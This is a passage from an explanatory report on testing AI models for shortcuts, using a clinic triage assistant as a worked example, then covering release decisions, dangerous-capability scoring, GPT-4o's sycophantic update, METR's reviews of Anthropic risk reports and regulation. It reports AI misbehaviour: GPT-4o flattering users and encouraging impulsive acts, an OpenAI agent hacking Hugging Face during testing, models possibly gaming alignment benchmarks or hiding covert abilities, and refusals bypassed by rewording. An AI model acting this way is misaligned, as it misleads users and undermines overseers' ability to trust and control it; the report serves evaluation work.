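Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. They give the AIME as an example of unrepresentative questions, because its writers choose numbers that are easy to handle without a calculator. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model performs with larger numbers.

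The clinic already has a test of 1,000 past messages, on which the assistant scores 94%. The nurses marked 850 of these messages routine, so a program that labeled every message routine would score 85%. The assistant got 810 of the routine messages and 130 of the 150 urgent ones right, so it missed 13% of the urgent messages.

The clinic next runs a partial-input test, which hides each message and shows the assistant only the category the patient chose from a menu, such as "new symptom" or "prescription". The assistant still marks 90 of the 150 urgent messages as urgent, but only 60 of the 850 routine ones. The category alone therefore predicts much of the answer, and the assistant may be treating prescription requests as routine regardless of their content. The clinic also checks for contamination and has the nurses relabel a sample.

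### Build the families

Staff can find other possible shortcuts by looking through the training data and the assistant's past mistakes. At this clinic they suspect that an alarmed tone or a word like "emergency" makes the assistant answer "urgent", and that a polite, unhurried message makes it answer "routine". They write families like this one:

| Version | Message | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
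| Original | "I've had a rash on my leg since yesterday. It fades when I press a glass on it. Could someone look at it this week?" | Routine |
| Reworded | "A rash came up on my leg yesterday. It goes away under a glass. Can I be seen this week?" | Routine |
| Tone changed | The original, with "PLEASE HELP!!!" at the start | Routine |
| Misleading word | The original, plus "I'll park by the emergency entrance" | Routine |
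| Neutral control | The original, plus "I'll park by the main entrance" | Routine |
| One fact changed | The original, except that the rash doesn't fade | Urgent |
| Prescription request | "Could I have more of my hay fever tablets?", then the original | Routine |

A rash that doesn't fade when pressed under a glass can be a sign of a dangerous infection. If a patient mentions one while politely asking for an appointment this week, an assistant that judges urgency by tone will classify the request as "routine".

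Half of the families start from an urgent message. In these, the new tone is relaxed, the misleading word is "routine" (as in "My routine eye test is in May"), and the changed fact makes the message routine. Without these families, the assistant could pass every changed-fact question by answering "urgent" more often.

Two nurses label every version without seeing the assistant's answers, and the clinic drops any family on which they disagree. Their expertise matters because details that seem irrelevant can be medically important. For example, a writer might add "I started new tablets last week" to the rash message as a distraction, but a new medicine can cause a serious rash.

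### Decide the analysis in advance

If the clinic chose its pass marks after seeing the results, it could pick ones that the assistant happened to meet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends *preregistration*, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start testing. The clinic's plan contains four rules:

- The assistant must catch at least 95% of urgent messages in every version, including the one where it does worst. (The next section discusses how high such thresholds should be.)
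- An unreadable answer counts as wrong, and the clinic also reports the number of unreadable answers.
- For each family, the clinic compares the assistant's majority answer on the original with its majority answer on each changed version, using McNemar's test.
- A drop counts as significant only if p is below 0.008. With six kinds of change and the usual threshold of 0.05, at least one would look significant by chance up to about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). Dividing 0.05 by six corrects for this.

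The plan must also specify the number of families. A *power analysis*, which calculates how likely a test is to detect an effect of a given size, can help determine this number. Suppose a change turns a right answer wrong in 12% of families and a wrong answer right in 3%. A test with 200 families would detect a significant drop about seven times in ten. With 50 families, it would do so less than one time in ten, and the clinic might wrongly conclude that the change was harmless.

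The clinic then divides the families into three sets. The network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result, and warns evaluators not to look at the final set while tuning. Its advice mainly concerns prompts and settings, but the same reasoning applies to retraining. It also says the number of questions in a set usually matters more than the percentages, so the clinic uses 5 families for exploration, 200 for development and 200 for the final test. All versions of a message stay in the same set, because a model that has trained on the original has partly seen its variants. Different people write the final families, so the assistant can't benefit from learning one writer's habits.

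Finally, the clinic randomly picks one of its suspected shortcuts, the prescription request, and saves it for the final test. The people who will fix the assistant do not see any examples of it.

| Stage (invented figures) | Families | Versions | Runs of each | Assistants | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 150 |
| First test | 200 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Same families after the fix | 200 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6,000 |
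| New families, before and after the fix | 200 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 14,000 |
| Total | | | | | 26,150 |

Researchers at Princeton, including the team that measured agents' reliability, also used five runs per task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, objecting that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

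### Examine the failures before fixing them

This table gives the percentage of right answers at each stage. Each figure comes from 1,000 answers, five for each of 200 families.

| Version (invented results) | First families, before → after the fix | New families, before → after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91 → 96 | 91 → 95 |
| Reworded | 90 → 96 | 90 → 94 |
| Tone changed | 83 → 97 | 84 → 93 |
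| Misleading word | 82 → 97 | 82 → 94 |
| Neutral control | 90 → 96 | 90 → 95 |
| One fact changed | 70 → 95 | 69 → 79 |
| Prescription request | Not used | 71 → 73 |

In the first test, the neutral sentence barely affected the score, so the misleading word itself, not the extra length, must have caused most of the drop. The changed facts caused the most errors. The assistant's majority answer was wrong for 60 families, and for 50 of these the assistant was wrong on all five runs. This pattern is useful because, as Princeton University's comment explains, developers can target a fix at tasks that a model always fails, but not at failures that move from task to task between runs.

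The clinic cannot yet conclude that the assistant relied on tone. There are only two possible answers, so any wrong answer to a changed-fact message matches the right answer to the original, whatever caused the error. The clinic therefore asks the assistant about each deciding fact directly, for example whether a rash that doesn't fade under a glass needs urgent attention. The assistant answers correctly for 48 of the 60 families, so in those cases it had the medical knowledge but didn't apply it to the message. In the other 12 it probably lacked the knowledge, and learning to ignore tone would not help.

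Staff should also read a sample of the failed responses in full. The network advises evaluators to sort failures by type and to look for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, which an average score can hide.

### Why retest on new families?

The developer now trains the assistant on the 200 development families, and the assistant's score on their changed-fact messages rises from 70% to 95%. The assistant may have learned either to check the facts or which answers go with these particular messages.

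Testing on new families separates the two explanations. The changed-fact score rose by 10 points on the new families, compared with 25 on those used in training, so more than half of the apparent improvement was specific to the training messages. The assistant's better handling of tone and misleading words mostly carried over. Its score on prescription requests, which it had not been trained on, hardly changed. The old assistant's results are an important control because they show that the new families were about as hard as the first ones.

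Similarly, in the HANS experiments, retraining fixed most of BERT's errors but seems to have taught it a new shortcut, which appeared on sentence types left out of the retraining. Current models may generalize better than BERT did, but a developer can find out only by testing the model on types of examples left out of its retraining.

A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it. Bean and colleagues point out that when researchers keep the techniques that raise a benchmark score, those techniques gradually become suited to that benchmark. Chance alone can produce this effect. Suppose the clinic tries 20 useless changes to the assistant's instructions, and each one flips the results of 20 of the 200 families at random, with each flip equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The best of the 20 changes would typically appear to raise the score by about four points.

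For the same reason, the clinic can use its final families as a fair test only once. Once developers have studied the failures on prescription requests and tried to fix them, those families become development data, and the next round needs a new final set.

### What to report beside the average

The fixed assistant's average over the seven versions of the new families is 89%. The clinic should report these figures with it:

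| Measure (invented results) | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 89% | 86–92% |
| Paired change, from the original to one fact changed | 16-point drop | 10–22 points |
| Worst version (prescription request) | 73% | 67–79% |
| Urgent messages caught in the worst version | 54% | 44–64% |
| Families with all 35 answers right | 48% | 41–55% |

The fourth row matters most to patients. The assistant marked 92% of the routine prescription requests correctly, as it would if it treated the word "prescription" as a sign that a request is routine, but it missed almost half of the urgent ones. It falls well short of the clinic's 95% requirement. Neither the 89% average nor the 95% score on the original messages shows this failure.

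In 36 of the 200 families, the assistant's majority answer was right on the original but wrong after the fact changed. The reverse happened in 4 families. The paired change is the difference, 32 out of 200, or 16%. A report should give both counts as well as the difference.

The last row measures consistency across five runs of seven versions, and one wrong label is enough to make a whole family fail. Researchers at Princeton University found a related problem in a customer-service benchmark, where errors in the answer key made agents look overconfident. When they used only verified tasks, almost every agent's confidence predicted its success better. Evaluators should therefore have someone recheck the labels of failed families before publishing a consistency score.

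The confidence intervals account for answers being grouped into families, as a mixed model would. The lowest of seven scores is likely to be low partly by chance, so the result for the worst version needs extra caution. Chance is unlikely to be the main explanation here, because the next lowest score is six points higher and the audit had already raised suspicions about the prescription shortcut.

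The comment from Princeton also recommends reporting how severe the failures are. An accuracy score gives the same weight to marking a mild cough as urgent, which wastes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and marking a possible sign of meningitis as routine, which could kill the patient.

### When should a benchmark be retired?

Evaluators should stop using a benchmark as evidence for a claim when any of these is true:

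- The best models' scores are too close together to distinguish, which evaluators call *saturation*.
- Models have probably seen the questions or answers in training.
- Developers have repeatedly used the results to choose between versions of a model.
- The benchmark has about as many faulty questions as the best model has errors.
- The product or its users have changed so much that the questions no longer represent them.

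The fourth condition is easy to overlook. If 6 of the clinic's 200 final families contained a wrong label, an assistant that answered every message correctly would be marked right on only 97% of families. It could score higher only by reproducing some of the mistakes. OpenAI abandoned both SWE-bench Verified and its successor partly because they contained faulty tasks.

A retired benchmark can still help detect regressions. If an update makes the assistant fail families it used to pass, something has probably gone wrong, even though passing them no longer proves much.

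*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) compares the ageing of benchmarks to coaching in human exams, where students can learn the format of a test instead of its subject. It recommends generating new and varied scenarios instead of keeping a fixed list. Putting new names and numbers into an old template would not be enough, because a model can learn the template. The clinic would need new symptoms, new writers and new kinds of misleading detail.

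### What does the protocol cost?

The clinic's procedure takes 26,150 model calls, compared with 1,000 for its old test. This is still cheap for short messages, costing about $65 in total if each call uses 500 tokens and the price is $5 per million tokens.

People's time costs far more. If two nurses each spend a minute on each of the 2,630 messages in the families, the labelling takes about 88 hours. At $50 an hour, that is roughly $4,400, not including pay for writing the messages. A language model could screen the variants first, and the nurses could then check every changed fact but only a sample of the rewordings. This would save time, but some faulty variants would get through.

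The balance is different for agents, because a single run can involve hundreds of steps. Evaluators who can't afford the full procedure should usually cut the number of runs before the number of families. They learn little about how the assistant handles chest pain by asking about the same rash ten times instead of five. But they should keep at least a few runs so they can tell repeatable failures from occasional ones. The network acknowledges that it has not settled which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize.

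Keeping the clinic's final families secret prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes, as with the private part of SWE-Bench Pro. The clinic could reduce this problem by publishing its development families and analysis plan, letting nurses from another clinic inspect the final set in confidence, and publishing that set after retiring it.

Another option is for an independent body to hold the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary scheme in which NIST tests models on data that it keeps from their developers. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. The scheme is also general, so it is unlikely to include messages like those the clinic receives, and it could supplement the clinic's own final test but not replace it.

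## How should the findings bear on a release decision?

The clinic's assistant failed its test, but the clinic doesn't have to abandon it. It could, for example, send all prescription requests to a nurse and consider the assistant for other messages. The company that built the underlying language model has a different decision to make, because it may be offering the model to thousands of customers whose uses it can't foresee. Both have roughly the same options:

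| Option | Developer of a general model | Organization with one use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Offer access to everyone | Let the model work without review |
| Restrict the uses | Admit only some customers, or ban some uses | Give the model only some kinds of input |
| Add a check | Filter requests and answers | Have a person or program review some answers |
| Release in stages | Start with a small share of users | Start at one site and recheck a sample of the work |
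| Delay | Retrain and retest | Wait for a better version |
| Decline | Keep the model in-house | Keep the current process |

A developer can't calculate how often a general model will fail in use, because each customer's inputs differ. But it can publish separate scores for reworded, misleading and changed questions, so that customers can estimate the failure rate for their own mix. If a new model still relies on a shortcut but scores better than its predecessor on all three, the shortcut is seldom a reason to withhold it. An organization deciding whether to use the model should compare it with whatever does the job now.

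### One accuracy, three decisions

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to send each customer's message to the right department. The model is right 95% of the time on familiar wording and 80% of the time on unfamiliar wording, and 30% of real messages are unfamiliar. Its expected accuracy is:

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% = 90.5%

In 1,000 messages, the model would misdirect 35 of the 700 with familiar wording and 60 of the 300 with unfamiliar wording, or 95 in total. A test with only familiar wording would have predicted 50.

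In this simplified example, a person can sort a message for $1 and never makes a mistake. When the model misdirects a message, the staff who receive it usually notice and forward it, which costs $2. If nobody notices, perhaps because a cancellation is mixed in with feedback forms, the mistake costs $200.

The company could also use a program that flags messages with unusual wording and sends them to a person. If it flags 80% of the unfamiliar messages and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones, the person sorts 310 messages and the model makes about 44 mistakes on the rest. The table gives the total cost per 1,000 messages, depending on how many of the model's mistakes the staff notice.

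| Arrangement | 99% noticed | 95% noticed | 90% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sorts everything | $378 | $1,131 | $2,071 |
| A person sorts the flagged messages | $483 | $828 | $1,258 |
| A person sorts everything | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The model is the same in every column, but the cheapest arrangement differs each time. The harm of a mistake matters just as much. If an unnoticed mistake cost $2,000 instead of $200, letting the model sort everything would cost about $2,090, even if 99% of mistakes were noticed.

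The pass mark should depend on the use, and it can be calculated from the same figures. Using the model alone costs less than using a person if the model's error rate, multiplied by the average cost of an error, is less than $1. The model therefore needs an accuracy of at least 75% if staff notice 99% of its mistakes, 92% if they notice 95%, and 95% if they notice 90%.

These estimates depend on the mix of messages staying the same. After a flood, many customers might describe damage that the company rarely sees. If 60% of messages were unfamiliar, the model would misdirect 140 in 1,000. A staged release can reveal such a change, but the company shouldn't rely on complaints to measure it, because people complain only about mistakes they notice. Staff should also re-sort a random sample of messages without seeing the model's choices.

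### Can anyone tell which inputs will fail?

Sending difficult messages to a person works only if something can recognize them. Unusual spelling is easy to detect, but pattern-matching failures are harder because the question looks familiar. A program that looks for odd wording would not send the clinic's polite message about a rash that doesn't fade to a person, because the message contains none. The model may also be confident in its wrong answer.

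The insurance company should therefore test its flagging program on messages that the model gets wrong, and compare it with random selection. If a person reviewed 310 messages chosen at random, about 66 mistakes would remain, compared with 44 if the program chose them. If the program did no better than random selection, any reduction in mistakes would come only from the extra human work the company was paying for.

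Information from outside the message is often more dependable. The clinic's patients choose "prescription" from a menu, so the clinic can route those requests to a nurse without interpreting them. But this routing would not be enough to meet the clinic's standard of 95% accuracy on urgent messages and 90% on routine ones. Half of the new messages with one changed fact were urgent, so an assistant that met the standard would score at least 92.5% on them, and this assistant scored only 79%.

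The clinic could still use the assistant to choose which messages a nurse reads first, as long as a nurse reads every message the same day. An emergency the assistant missed would then wait for hours, not indefinitely. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long urgent messages wait now. The clinic should also test the nurse and the assistant together, because a nurse may read a message less carefully when it is labeled "routine".

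The average effect per message is a poor guide when a mistake could kill someone, because small savings on many thousands of messages could outweigh a death in the total. Few clinics would accept that. A better rule is to limit how often the model makes the most dangerous kind of mistake, and the rate at which nurses now miss urgent messages is a sensible starting point for that limit.

### Why dangerous abilities need the opposite treatment

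A shortcut inflates the score for a useful skill, so the cautious choice is to plan around the model's worst results for that skill, but around its best results for a dangerous ability.

Suppose a model finds security flaws in 60% of the programs in a test, but in only 35% after testers rename the variables and rearrange the code without changing what it does. A company with unusual code should expect a rate closer to 35% when it uses the model for defence. Anyone assessing whether criminals could misuse the model should use 60%, because plenty of real software resembles the original programs and criminals can choose their targets.

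Attackers can also reword a request, supply worked examples and try again. If a model succeeds at a task on 10% of independent tries, 50 tries will produce at least one success 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), and one is enough for an attacker who can recognize it. This makes pass@k (the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds) a better measure of misuse risk than pass^k (the chance that all k succeed). Testers may also give a model fewer resources than attackers would. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a July meeting of AI safety researchers, lists as one of the field's weaknesses that evaluators use only a fraction of the computing power available in real use.

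Failure on odd wording is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and assessors should not use it to lower a risk rating. Anthropic followed a similar principle in its biological tests of Claude Sonnet 5. It tested several versions from different points in training, plus one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It applied the protections meant for models that can, because it already applied them to less capable models.

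A danger score can also be too high, for instance if the model has memorized the answers. Overrating the danger can lead to filters that block legitimate biology questions. An assessor who suspects memorization should write new tasks in plain wording and lower the rating only if the model fails them even with many tries, ample computing power and no safeguards.

Tests should cover safeguards as well as useful skills. If a model refuses a harmful request in ordinary wording but complies when the grammar changes, the release decision should be based on the compliance, because an attacker can use the wording that works.

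### Has such a test ever stopped a release?

There seems to be no public case of a developer stopping or delaying a release because a model failed an invariance or sensitivity test. Unreported cases may exist, since a developer that found a shortcut and retrained the model before release would have little reason to announce it.

The results that developers publish have mostly affected how they report scores. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened coding answers for memorization and left one contaminated image benchmark out of the system card, but neither check determined who got access to the model. Anthropic limited access to a small group of partners, for defensive security work only, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company's scaling policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, did not require this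 limit. Anthropic had also held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely, because it was concerned that the model might damage internal systems.

Other safety concerns have caused delays. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI postponed a model's release in August 2026, citing a safety review. The same week, OpenAI announced it would slow development after one of its agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing.

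### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of good scores leading to a bad release comes from OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

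OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The update had done well on the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their responses with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers' doubts, a choice it later called "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the company's biggest mistake.

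The A/B test had a flaw that resembles a shortcut. It partly measured how often users gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had used the same kind of feedback as a new reward in training. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, even when it is no better. The ratings in the test couldn't reveal this problem because they were the same kind of signal the training had used.

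A sensitivity test might have caught the problem. Testers could have presented the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, or given the model a sound plan and a reckless one from equally enthusiastic users. A model that praised the sound and reckless plans equally would have been responding to the users' enthusiasm.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring limited the damage, but only after the update had reached ordinary users. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers, and to block future releases if testers have concerns, even when the measured results look good.

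### What METR found in Anthropic's evidence

Outside reviewers can ask whether the evidence supports a developer's conclusion, which is a separate question from whether the conclusion is right. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates risks from AI, has done this for several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe.

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models had limited abilities, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based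 partly on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A conclusion that the risk is low mainly because the models can't do much harm is only as reliable as the tests of what they can do. A model's failure on such a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own argument that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. High scores can also be uninformative. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had become saturated, so they could no longer show that a model was below the level of concern.

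METR studied that subject with much more access, using extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had taken a similar position on the previous report in May, accepting the conclusion about automated research but judging the evidence inadequate.

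The two autumn reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't directly show how much a reviewer's access affects the verdict. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Reviewers who have only a report can find gaps in its argument but can't run the tests needed to fill them.

To check for shortcuts before a release, outside evaluators need, besides being able to send questions, the model's full reasoning, a version without safeguards, records of the developer's own tests, and an account of what training rewarded. They also need either access to the activations or staff at the company who will run internal measurements for them. They need enough time as well, as Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra showed. Evaluators who need the developer's approval to publish should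 at least be free to say if the developer removed something important, as METR was in November.

### What do regulators require?

The rules follow the same division between general models and particular uses. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons. Developers that sign it agree to three standards for their evaluations:

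- Internal validity: the results are correct for the setting tested.
- External validity: the results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test.
- Reproducibility: others can obtain the same results with the same method.

They also agree to draw out a model's abilities thoroughly, so that a weak test doesn't make a dangerous model look safe. The code doesn't specifically require invariance or sensitivity tests, but a developer would struggle to demonstrate external validity without checking whether its results hold when the wording changes. The chapter doesn't cover ordinary shortcuts, such as one that misdirects an insurance message.

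Medical-device regulators start from the intended use. In 2021, regulators in the US, Canada and the UK jointly published ten guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles call for test data that are independent of the training data, patients who represent the intended population, and tests under clinically relevant conditions. Under the principles, makers should also assess how people and the software perform together and monitor the product after release. The principles set no pass marks and don't specify which changes of wording to test. But for a tool that reads patients' messages, clinically relevant conditions would have to include the many ways patients write.

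A tool that ranks messages by urgency may count as a medical device, depending on the country and on what its maker claims it does. The clinic should find out whether it does before using the assistant, because a good score on a general benchmark would not replace evidence about this use.

### Should pass marks be fixed in advance?

Setting a pass mark before testing makes it harder for people who want a particular result to sway the release decision. A developer that has spent months on a model and announced a launch date will be tempted to excuse a disappointing score. If the mark is published, outsiders can also check whether the developer kept to it, which they couldn't do with a promise to use good judgement.

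That protection is weaker if the developer can change the mark. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over such a change. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, criticized Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, whatever its competitors did. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its two 2026 risk reports. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as saturated tests, but it should explain the change before it knows whether its next model falls above or below the new threshold.

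A fixed mark also gives developers a target to train for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) objects that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Testing on unseen item families makes gaming harder, but it can't help when nobody knows what to measure. GPT-4o's update could have passed any mark on OpenAI's existing tests, because none of them measured sycophancy.

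Chance is an easier problem to handle. Suppose the clinic tests 100 urgent messages and passes any assistant that catches at least 95. An assistant that catches 93% of urgent messages in the long run would pass about three times in ten, and one that catches 97% would fail about one time in twelve.

The clinic could instead require results that rule out a true rate below 95% with 95% confidence, but such a strict standard is practical only with a large enough test. With 100 messages, an assistant could miss only one, and about four in five assistants with a true rate of 97% would fail. With 1,000 messages, an assistant could miss up to 38, and more than nine in ten assistants with that same true rate would pass.

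Most of these objections apply to treating a pass as permission to release. A developer can avoid that by treating the pass mark as a minimum requirement. A model that scores below it isn't released for that use. If a model passes, someone still has to read its failures, listen to the testers and consider what the tests left out. If testers have doubts that no score reflects, the developer should delay the release long enough to turn those doubts into a test.
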